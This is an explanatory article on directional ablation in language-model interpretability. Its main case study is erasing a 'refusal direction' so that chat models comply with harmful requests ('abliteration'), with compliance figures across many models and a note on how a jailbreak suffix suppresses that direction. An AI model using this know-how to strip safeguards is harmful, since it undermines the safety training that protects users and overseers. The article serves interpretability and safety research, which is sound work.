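# Directional ablation in language models: what erasing a feature shows about behaviour

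## What is directional ablation, and why test a model this way?

Directional ablation is a way to test what a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, relies on internally. A researcher picks one direction in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes between prompt and reply), removes whatever lies along that direction while the model runs, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the direction tracks whether a film review is positive. If the model can no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones after the removal, it probably relied on that direction to do so.

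Directional ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs through the computations that produce them. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied it to sentiment. Its best-known use is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) erased a direction tied to refusing harmful requests.

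### The residual stream and its directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It produces a whole reply by repeating this step, one token at a time. Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which starts as a stored entry for the token at that position. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

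This running vector is the residual stream. The description of it as a channel that all layers share goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, explains that this means the residual stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling step between layers. Whatever an early layer passes to a later one travels through this sum, so an experimenter can intercept it by editing the sum, whichever part of the network it came from.

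A chat model is a language model trained further on dialogue and on following instructions, and usually on declining harmful requests. This training changes the numbers stored in the network but not its structure, so a chat model has a residual stream like any other transformer, and the same experiments work on it.

Single entries of the residual stream rarely mean much, because the architecture doesn't reserve any entry for a particular piece of information. Researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input or of the coming output that a model may represent internally, such as the language of a text, its sentiment, or the harmfulness of a request. The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a unit vector (an arrow of length 1) in activation space. The coordinate of an activation along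 that direction is supposed to be high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of inputs.

Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that a model represents each feature as a single direction as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear methods have worked for many features in many models, but some documented features lie along curves or spread over several interacting directions. For those, removing a single direction would erase only part of what the model represents.

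### Readable and used

Researchers used probes to read features out of activations long before anyone erased directions from chat models. A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activation's entries, trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. If the probe does well on new examples, the property can be decoded from the activations. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers used probes to find many properties that language models encode.

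The catalogue did not show whether the models used these properties, because a probe's high accuracy doesn't show what the model's output depends on. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target. For example, common words tend to belong to certain parts of speech, so a probe that has learned word frequency will look as if it had found grammar.

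In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct test, removing the property to see whether the model gets worse at its job. They used BERT, an older model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final vector for each word. Then they projected out the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the best classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Finally, they passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and recorded how often it still produced the right word.

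A drop in accuracy could come from general damage to the model, so the researchers added two checks. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly drawn directions. They also restored the erased property as an explicit label, with some retraining of the final step, to see whether accuracy recovered. It mostly did, which suggests that the missing property accounted for most of the loss.

All figures in the table are percentages from Elazar and colleagues. Word-prediction accuracy starts at about 94 percent because BERT's input included the word it had to output.

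| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest class | Word prediction, intact | After erasing the property | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
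| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 13.22 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Syntactic dependency | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

A probe could tell where phrases start with 85 percent accuracy, far above guessing, but BERT predicted words no worse without that information (very slightly better, in fact). Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six data points can't settle much about a correlation, but the phrase results alone show that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can find in it. The pattern was similar when the researchers hid the word from BERT, a harder task on which the intact model scored about 57 percent.

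The results in the phrase rows show only that the model didn't use phrase boundaries after they were erased at the very end of the network. It may have used them earlier. When the same researchers erased phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, with the words hidden, word prediction got somewhat worse.

The bottom row of the table has a different problem. Random erasure was nearly as destructive as erasing syntactic dependency, so the row is weak evidence that syntactic dependency is the most important property. The procedure had removed 738 directions, and a model that loses that many will struggle whatever they encoded. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the properties and found the problem to be worse than the original figures suggest. With the original eraser, random removal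 did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. They then switched to an eraser that removes one direction per class, computed from class averages. For fine part of speech, this meant removing 45 directions instead of 765. Word prediction fell from 94.12 to 65.39 percent, while randomly removing the same number of directions left it at 93.85. The reasoning behind amnesic probing held up, but the method needed an eraser that removes far fewer directions.

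The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears in newer chat models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model that was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features of which only a few are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Averaged over five runs, erasing features that were on both lists flipped 10.5 percent of the answers. Erasing an equal number of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped 5.9 percent, and erasing random ones flipped 1.0 percent. Larger sets of shared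 features flipped up to 27 percent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, about six times that of random features, but nobody could have told them apart from the shared features by the probe's weights alone.

### The operation

Directional ablation narrows the eraser to a single direction. Write x for an activation and r̂ for the unit vector along the direction. Arditi and colleagues define the operation as

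x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the coordinate of x along r̂, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and the formula subtracts this part.

Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and x = (3, 1, 2).

- The coordinate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6.
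- The part of x along r̂ is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0).
- Subtracting it leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2).

The new coordinate along r̂ is 0.6 × 1.44 + 0.8 × (−1.08) = 0, as it should be. The edit is one-dimensional even though two of the three entries changed. The old and new vectors both have coordinate 1.8 along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to r̂, and the third entry is still 2.

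The original vector also can't be recovered from the ablated one. The vector (3.6, 1.8, 2) differs from x only in its coordinate along r̂, which is 3.6 instead of 2.6, and ablation also turns it into (1.44, −1.08, 2). If the model used that coordinate to distinguish a mildly positive review from a very positive one, the next layer now receives the same vector for both. Amnesic probing uses the same projection but takes the direction from a probe's weights.

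However, later layers can undo a single erasure. If the next layer adds (1, 0, 0) to the ablated vector, the coordinate along r̂ is 0.6 again. A later layer can recompute the feature from related information elsewhere in the vector, or copy it through attention from an unedited position. Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in BERT. After they erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, newly trained probes on the later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

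Later layers can rewrite the component after it is erased at one layer, so researchers usually repeat the projection at every layer and every token position. Arditi and colleagues apply it after each attention step and each MLP, so that none of the direction's component carries over from one step to the next. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same, for the same reason. Researchers can also build the projection into the model's weights, which gives identical results.

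Erasing a direction everywhere complicates the comparison because it can affect more than the behaviour being tested. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give in after a correct first answer, but the erasure changed the first answers too. The comparison therefore covers only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the erasure.

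Some experimenters do erase at one layer at a time, to see where in the network a feature matters. *LangFIR* (2026) reports a harmless example, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and features that track which language a text is in. At each layer, the experimenters erased the two features most specific to a given language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Prediction got substantially worse for texts in that language and hardly changed for the others. This is about as clear as such results get, because the damage matched the features' labels. English was the exception. Erasing its features made almost no difference at most layers, possibly because information about English is mixed up with general concepts. Few people would conclude from this that the model doesn't use English.

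### Neighbouring methods

Several other interventions work on the same activations, and papers often combine them, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. Activation addition, also called steering, adds a multiple of the direction to induce a behaviour. For example, adding twice r̂ to the vector x above gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises the coordinate from 2.6 to 4.6. Activation patching replaces an activation, or only its coordinate along a direction, with the value from another input, so a model processing "This movie was terrible" continues with a value from "This movie was great". Deleting a whole component, for instance by setting the output of one attention unit to zero or to its average, removes everything it contributes, whether or not that relates to the feature under study.

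Directional ablation is narrower than deleting a component, and unlike addition or patching, it supplies no new value for the feature. The model runs with that one coordinate at zero. Researchers use it when they have a direction that seems to track a feature and want to know whether a behaviour relies on that feature. This is a causal question, so a good probe is not enough to answer it.

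## What happened when the refusal direction was erased?

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The models ranged in size from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their developers did not all use the same kind of safety training, so a result that holds for all 13 models is unlikely to come from one company's training method.

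For each model, the researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and, separately, for 128 harmless ones. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector called the difference-in-means. They did this at many places in the network and kept the vector that worked best on a small validation set.

They then erased this direction throughout the network while the model answered 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and privacy. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a Meta model for detecting harmful content, classified as safe. Both scores are needed because a reply can contain an apology and still comply with the request, or contain no apology and still be harmless.

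### Removing and inducing refusal

The models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests, but erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals and led to harmful replies in all the models. For Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 95 percent to 1 percent and the safety score from 97 percent to 15 percent. With 100 requests, the standard error on that last figure is about 3.6 points, so chance can't explain such a large drop. About one reply in seven was still safe, although hardly any contained a refusal phrase. Some of these safe replies were sensible answers. When the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round.

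The paper also gives a quicker measure for all 13 models, the log-odds that a reply will open with a typical refusal word. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative values mean that a refusal is unlikely. The researchers kept only those harmful validation requests for which the log-odds were positive before the erasure. Afterwards the average ranged from −4.2 for Qwen 72B, a probability of about 1.5 percent, to −14.4 for Gemma 2B. These numbers slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers had used the same requests to choose the direction.

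In the reverse test, the researchers added the difference-in-means vector to the activations while the models answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. The models started refusing these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous. This is useful evidence because general damage to a network could plausibly stop it from refusing, but is unlikely to make it refuse a question about yoga in fluent sentences. The effect varied between models. On the harmless validation instructions, the log-odds of a refusal after the addition averaged 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, which is barely above even odds.

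The edited Llama-3 8B still repeated a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to, so the erasure doesn't seem to just block the words models use to refuse. They also gave it five requests and asked which ones it should reject. It picked the same three as the unedited model, though its reasons were muddled. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edited model could still tell which requests it was supposed to turn down.

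Some strings of apparent nonsense make a chat model comply when a user appends them to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues took one such string that worked on Qwen 1.8B and, without editing the model, measured how closely its activations lined up with the refusal direction. The alignment stayed high with random strings of the same length, but the effective string lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads (separate units within the attention steps) that normally contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The result covers only one string and one small model, but in this case the alignment and the refusals fell together.

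### Side effects

The missing refusals would mean little if the erasure had badly damaged the models, so the researchers ran standard benchmarks before and after building the erasure into the weights. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, ARC contains school science questions, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA covers matters on which many people hold false beliefs. For the largest model in each family, the table gives the score after the edit, with the change in points in brackets.

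| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 (+0.1) | 51.7 (+0.2) | 31.3 (−0.7) | 44.7 (−2.4) |
| Yi 34B | 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.6 (+0.7) | 65.5 (+0.5) | 51.9 (−3.5) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.1 (+0.1) | 65.2 (−0.2) | 54.5 (+1.5) | 51.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.8 (−0.1) | 71.5 (−0.3) | 90.8 (−0.4) | 59.5 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 76.5 (−0.7) | 67.2 (−0.4) | 76.3 (+0.8) | 55.0 (−1.4) |

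Scores in the first three columns hardly changed. Among the smaller models, the clear exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B.

The researchers attribute the losses on TruthfulQA to its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse. In their example, a question presupposes a government cover-up of alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model called it an "eternal question" and listed reasons why governments might keep quiet. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by checking whether the losses were concentrated in the sensitive categories. The example would also make sense if the direction helps the model reject false premises in general.

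Erasing the direction and subtracting the difference-in-means vector, which is activation addition in reverse, both brought Llama-3 8B's refusal score down to 1 percent. Erasure raised the model's error in predicting text like its own normal replies from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. This is probably because harmless requests already have a low coordinate along the direction, so erasure barely changes their activations, while subtraction pushes them outside the range the model usually works in.

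### Llama-2 and its system prompt

The biggest exception to the result is in the paper. Operators of chat models often place a system prompt, a block of general instructions, before the user's first message. In a second evaluation, Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models, with and without their default system prompts, on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The figures are the percentage of requests that led to a completion HarmBench's own classifier judged harmful.

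| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its system prompt, the edited Llama-2 70B behaved almost like the unedited model. The researchers tested whether the prompt's wording was the reason. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. When they gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the rate of harmful completions dropped only slightly, from 79.2 to 75.5 percent for the 7B model and from 84.3 to 78.0 percent for the 14B. They also tried 12 different system prompts on both families. Llama-2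 7B averaged 30.0 percent harmful completions, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen 7B averaged 76.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9. They concluded that Llama-2 may respond more to system-level instructions, and left the question for later work.

This matters for the causal claim. The coordinate along the refusal direction is zero whether or not there is a system prompt. Yet the edited Llama-2 7B avoided harmful content on about 77 percent of the requests with the prompt and 20 percent without it. The model must have some way of not complying that doesn't go through this direction. (The classifier counts harmful completions, so a vague or useless answer has the same effect on the figures as a refusal.)

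The model may simply be following the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful text, as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. The system prompt may instead change how the model represents harmful requests, so that a direction found without one misses part of what drives refusal when one is present. The researchers computed their directions without a system prompt and report no comparison with directions computed with one. In either case, whether Llama-2 relies on the direction depends on the context of the request.

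### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues claim that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal" in each model. They call it necessary because models stop refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. The claim fits their data well as a summary of average behaviour on requests without a system prompt, but the Llama-2 results show that it is too strong as a general statement about these models.

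The researchers were more cautious about what the direction means. They called it the "refusal direction" because intervening on it changes whether a model refuses, but they said it might represent harm or danger, or something with no straightforward interpretation. One of their findings suggests that it represents harm. In all four pairs of base and chat models they checked, the base model's activations lined up with the chat model's refusal direction much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, even though base models have had no chat training and don't refuse requests. So the representation probably existed before safety training, which then connected it to refusal.

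They also described the work as an existence proof. Their method found a direction that works in each model, but it relied on rules of thumb and was probably not the best available. They considered each of their measures of the models' coherence flawed in some way, and they warned that the result might not carry over to other models, especially larger and proprietary ones.

### Newer models

The basic effect is easy to reproduce. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a model refused 60 of 64 harmful prompts (93.8 percent) normally and 4 (6.3 percent) after the direction was erased. Erasing the direction at a single layer lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −4.1, and erasing it at every layer lowered them to −12.6. This difference would be expected if later layers write back part of what the single-layer erasure removes.

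*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds no uniform trend in how well they resist the method. "Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal in this way.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports the steepest decline in the effect of erasure as model size increases. It tested four sizes of Qwen3, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it replies. Erasing the difference-in-means direction raised the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer from 20 to 80 percent in the 1.7B model and from 2 to 51 percent in the 4B, but from zero to only 7 percent in the 8B and 6 percent in the 14B. In Qwen2.5 7B, an older model without a chain of thought, the share rose from 1 to 65 percent.

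Winninger also erased random directions as a control. This changed nothing in the 8B and 14B models, but it raised harmful compliance in the 1.7B model from 22 to 45 percent. General damage to the smallest model may therefore explain a good part of its high compliance after the refusal direction was erased.

In the original experiment, Qwen 72B complied with 78 percent of HarmBench requests, though it is about five times the size of the largest Qwen3 model here, so size alone does not explain the weaker effect in the Qwen3 models. The difference must come from something about the newer models or from how Winninger found the directions. When he erased five directions together, computed by another method, Qwen3 8B's compliance rate rose to 73 percent. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that the single-direction account is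 incomplete.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had already tested reasoning models, including the same Qwen3 8B. To find the refusal direction, they compared requests the model had reliably refused with requests it had reliably answered, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. They computed two versions of the direction for each model, one from the prompt and one from the chain of thought, and the ranges in the table cover both. A language model graded every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The refusal columns show the share of requests with an average grade below 0.4, out of 487 new requests, some of them borderline. The last column shows the average grade on 24 requests that all four models had refused before erasure.

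| Model | Refused normally (%) | Refused after erasure (%) | Average grade on the 24 requests after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 0.4–10.1 | 0.29–0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 3.9–4.1 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 7.5–8.5 | 0.50–0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 3.5–7.0 | 0.52–0.56 |

The refusal columns look almost as good as the original result, but they overstate how much the models complied. A request no longer counts as refused once the model's average score on it passes 0.4, which can happen when the model complies in only half of its attempts. The last column is more informative, and it shows that Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B ended up roughly halfway between refusing and complying on the 24 requests.

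Halfway is still far more than the 7 percent Winninger found for Qwen3 8B. The two studies used different requests and graders, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but differences between the directions they erased probably explain part of such a wide gap. A weak result in one study therefore doesn't rule out that erasing another single direction in the same model would work better.

Erasing the refusal direction also did more damage to reasoning models' other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues usually found relative losses of 5 to 30 percent on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, whereas the average loss in the original experiment, excluding TruthfulQA, was under 1 percent. The two experiments used different benchmarks, and small disruptions may have more time to build up over long chains of thought.

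The chain of thought may also explain why the erasure was less reliable. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying from its first word, but a reasoning model can make that choice during its chain of thought. When Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several replies from the same chain of thought, the replies agreed with each other much more than replies from different chains did. In one of the DeepSeek models, one opening sentence could lead to consistent refusal and another with nearly the same meaning to consistent compliance. Erasing a direction from the activations doesn't delete such a sentence, which remains part of the model's input as it generates the rest.

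Results conflict most for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose safety training teaches it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes the model's refusal. One direction turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent compliance, and another turned none. A third removed refusal in 88 percent of cases, but only because the output became incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues also saw some incoherence. With one version of the direction, the model failed to finish about 40 percent of its outputs on the 24 requests, compared with 2.4 percent normally. But they graded unfinished outputs as zero, and nearly all the finished ones complied, so incoherence can't explain their result.

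A third study supports them, using a different intervention. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) subtracted the difference-in-means vector in GPT-OSS-20B and two other models that send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. They got harmful answers to between 65 and 95 percent of 100 requests, not counting incoherent replies, across three conditions: no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse, and a longer prompt with safety guidelines, modelled on Llama-2's. Neither prompt protected these models the way Llama-2's system prompt had protected Llama-2. But subtraction can push the coordinate along the direction well below its normal range. The results therefore show that a single direction can switch off refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, but not that the model normally relies on that direction to refuse.

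## What does a change in behaviour imply about the model's computation?

Suppose a model refuses a request, a researcher erases one direction, and the model then complies. The refusal of that request depended on the coordinate along the direction, because the researcher changed nothing else. Researchers usually want to conclude more. They may want to say that the refusal depended on the feature they named the direction after, such as the harmfulness of the request. They may also want to say that the refusal depended on nothing else, which would make the direction the mechanism of refusal.

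If a model stops refusing harmful requests after a researcher erases a direction, that doesn't show that the direction represents harmfulness or that refusal depends on it alone. If the harmful requests used to find the direction all mention weapons, the direction may represent weapons instead, and erasing it could still stop the refusals. Refusal may also depend on many other coordinates that the researcher didn't erase.

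*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. An experiment that changes an activation and counts refusals supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that a given set of experiments can't distinguish. After a successful erasure, the class usually still contains several quite different hypotheses.

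### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Erasing a feature tests whether the model's behaviour counterfactually depends on it, an idea that interpretability research takes from philosophy. In David Lewis's standard definition, an event E depends on C if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and would not have occurred if C had not (Mueller 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*).

A coordinate is necessary for a behaviour if removing or replacing the coordinate stops the behaviour on inputs that normally produce it, and sufficient if supplying the coordinate starts the behaviour on inputs that normally don't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the more careful phrases "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore", and points out that neither implies the other.

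Claims of necessity and sufficiency are incomplete until the researcher specifies the inputs, the replacement value and the outcome. For example, a model may complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where it handles the language. Setting the activations to zero removes both kinds of information. The choice of outcome also limits what a researcher can conclude. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measures necessity and sufficiency by the change in a probe's reading, so it makes no claim about the words the model predicts.

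A coordinate mediates an input's effect on behaviour if changing the input changes the coordinate, and this in turn changes the behaviour. Causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists also use, measures how much of the effect passes through a given mediator. Mediators in a model can be neurons, attention heads or directions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises its survey of interpretability research by type of mediator.

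Write a for an input that produces the behaviour, a′ for a comparison input that doesn't, and M for the mediator. Y(a) is the outcome when the model processes a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when it processes a with the mediator set to its value on a′. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, distinguish two quantities, each averaged over many pairs of inputs:

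- Natural indirect effect: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which is what the model loses when the mediator takes its comparison value.
- Pure indirect effect: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which is what the model gains when the mediator alone takes its active value.

The interaction is the natural effect minus the pure effect. It is zero when the mediator contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the network is doing.

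The difference between the two measures often isn't zero, and its size depends on the inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". When the comparison prompts only swapped the two names, the two measures gave almost identical rankings of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.919. When the comparison prompts had no repeated name, the correlation fell to 0.509. The model and the task were the same, so saying that a head "matters for the task" has no definite meaning unless the comparison prompts are specified.

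### Four small circuits

Four artificial circuits show how erasing a coordinate can produce the same result even when the coordinate plays different roles. In each circuit, f is the coordinate the researcher erases, and g and c are other quantities in the network. On the input under study, f, g and c all equal 1. On a neutral input they equal 0, except in the last circuit, where f is always 1.

- Sole cause: the model acts if f > 0.5. Erasing f leaves 0, so the model stops acting.
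- Backup: the model acts if max(f, g) > 0.5. Erasing f leaves g at 1, so the model still acts.
- Gate: the model acts if f·c > 0.5. Erasing f makes the product 0, so the model stops acting, although c is as important as f.
- Constant support: the model acts if f + c > 1.5. Erasing f lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the model stops acting, although only c distinguishes the inputs on which it acts.

Erasing f stops the behaviour in every circuit except the backup. In the constant-support circuit, the behaviour depends on f even though f carries no information, so no probe could use it to predict what the model will do. This is the reverse of BERT's phrase boundaries, which a probe could read but the final prediction step didn't need.

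The table shows the effects of patching f between inputs or adding 1 to it. An "acting input" is one on which the model normally acts.

| Circuit | Acting input, erase f | Acting input, patch in neutral f | Neutral input, patch in active f | Neutral input, add 1 to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | Stops | Stops | Starts | Starts |
| Backup | Still acts | Still acts | Starts | Starts |
| Gate | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect |
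| Constant support | Stops | Still acts | No effect | Starts |

Each of the four circuits has a different pair of results in the two patching columns. If an action counts as 1 and no action as 0, the natural and pure indirect effects are 1 and 1 for the sole cause, 0 and 1 for the backup, 1 and 0 for the gate, and 0 and 0 for constant support. The sole cause and constant support have the same results as each other in the outer columns, which show erasure and addition.

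### Patching f between inputs

Patching exposes constant support because it replaces f with its value on another input, which is also 1. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the effects of erasing and patching a component do not limit each other in an idealised model where components simply add to a score. Erasing a component changes the score by the component's level on the current input, while patching it changes the score by the difference between its levels on the two inputs.

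In practice, a coordinate can have both a constant part and an informative part. Suppose its average is 5 on harmless requests and 7 on harmful ones. On a typical harmful request, patching changes the coordinate from 7 to 5, while erasure changes it to 0, far below either average. If only erasure stops the behaviour, the behaviour may simply require the coordinate to stay above some minimum.

Khemais also gives an example in which patching has a larger effect than erasure. Two components each contribute −0.5 on one input and 1 on another. The score on the first input is −1, and the model changes its decision if the score rises above zero. Patching either component raises the score to 0.5 and changes the decision, while erasing either raises it only to −0.5. A researcher would therefore consider each component decisive after patching alone, but dispensable after erasure alone. The other component's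 contribution doesn't change after the erasure, so a weak effect of erasure isn't always a sign of self-repair.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, made a similar comparison in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but with the outputs of whole components instead of single directions. They set a component's output to zero or replaced it with the output from another prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one changed. If the replacement has the larger effect, the component carries content specific to the prompt. If zeroing has the larger effect, the model depends more on the component being active than on what it carries for that prompt.

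On factual questions, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP with its output from another prompt had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it, measured by the squared change. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", substituting the output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. Three standard importance scores had ranked this MLP between ninth and thirteenth of 24 components. For the later MLPs, zeroing had a similar or larger effect than replacement.

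Choosing the other prompt carefully can also test whether a component carries the feature attributed to it. Guo and colleagues used prompts that shared either the subject of the question or the relation it asked about (such as citizenship). On their scale, the effect of replacing the first MLP's output fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same, so the MLP mainly carried the relation. Tigges and colleagues applied the same idea to a single direction by swapping only the sentiment coordinate between reviews. A researcher who suspects that a "harmfulness" direction tracks weapons could similarly swap its coordinate between harmful requests that involve weapons and harmful requests that don't.

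Patching can also miss a feature's role. In the gate circuit, some inputs fail to produce the behaviour because c is 0, although f is 1. Patching f from one of these inputs has no effect, so the test needs an input with a different value of f. A feature that is the same in both prompts looks like constant support even if it varies across other prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden shows which components distinguish the two leaders, but not which ones detect that the question is about a political leader.

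### Supplying f, and erasing f and g together

Supplying f on a neutral input produces the behaviour if f is the sole cause, but not if f is a gate, because c is 0 on that input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Disrupting the head's output breaks the completion. But restoring that output alone in a run on random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

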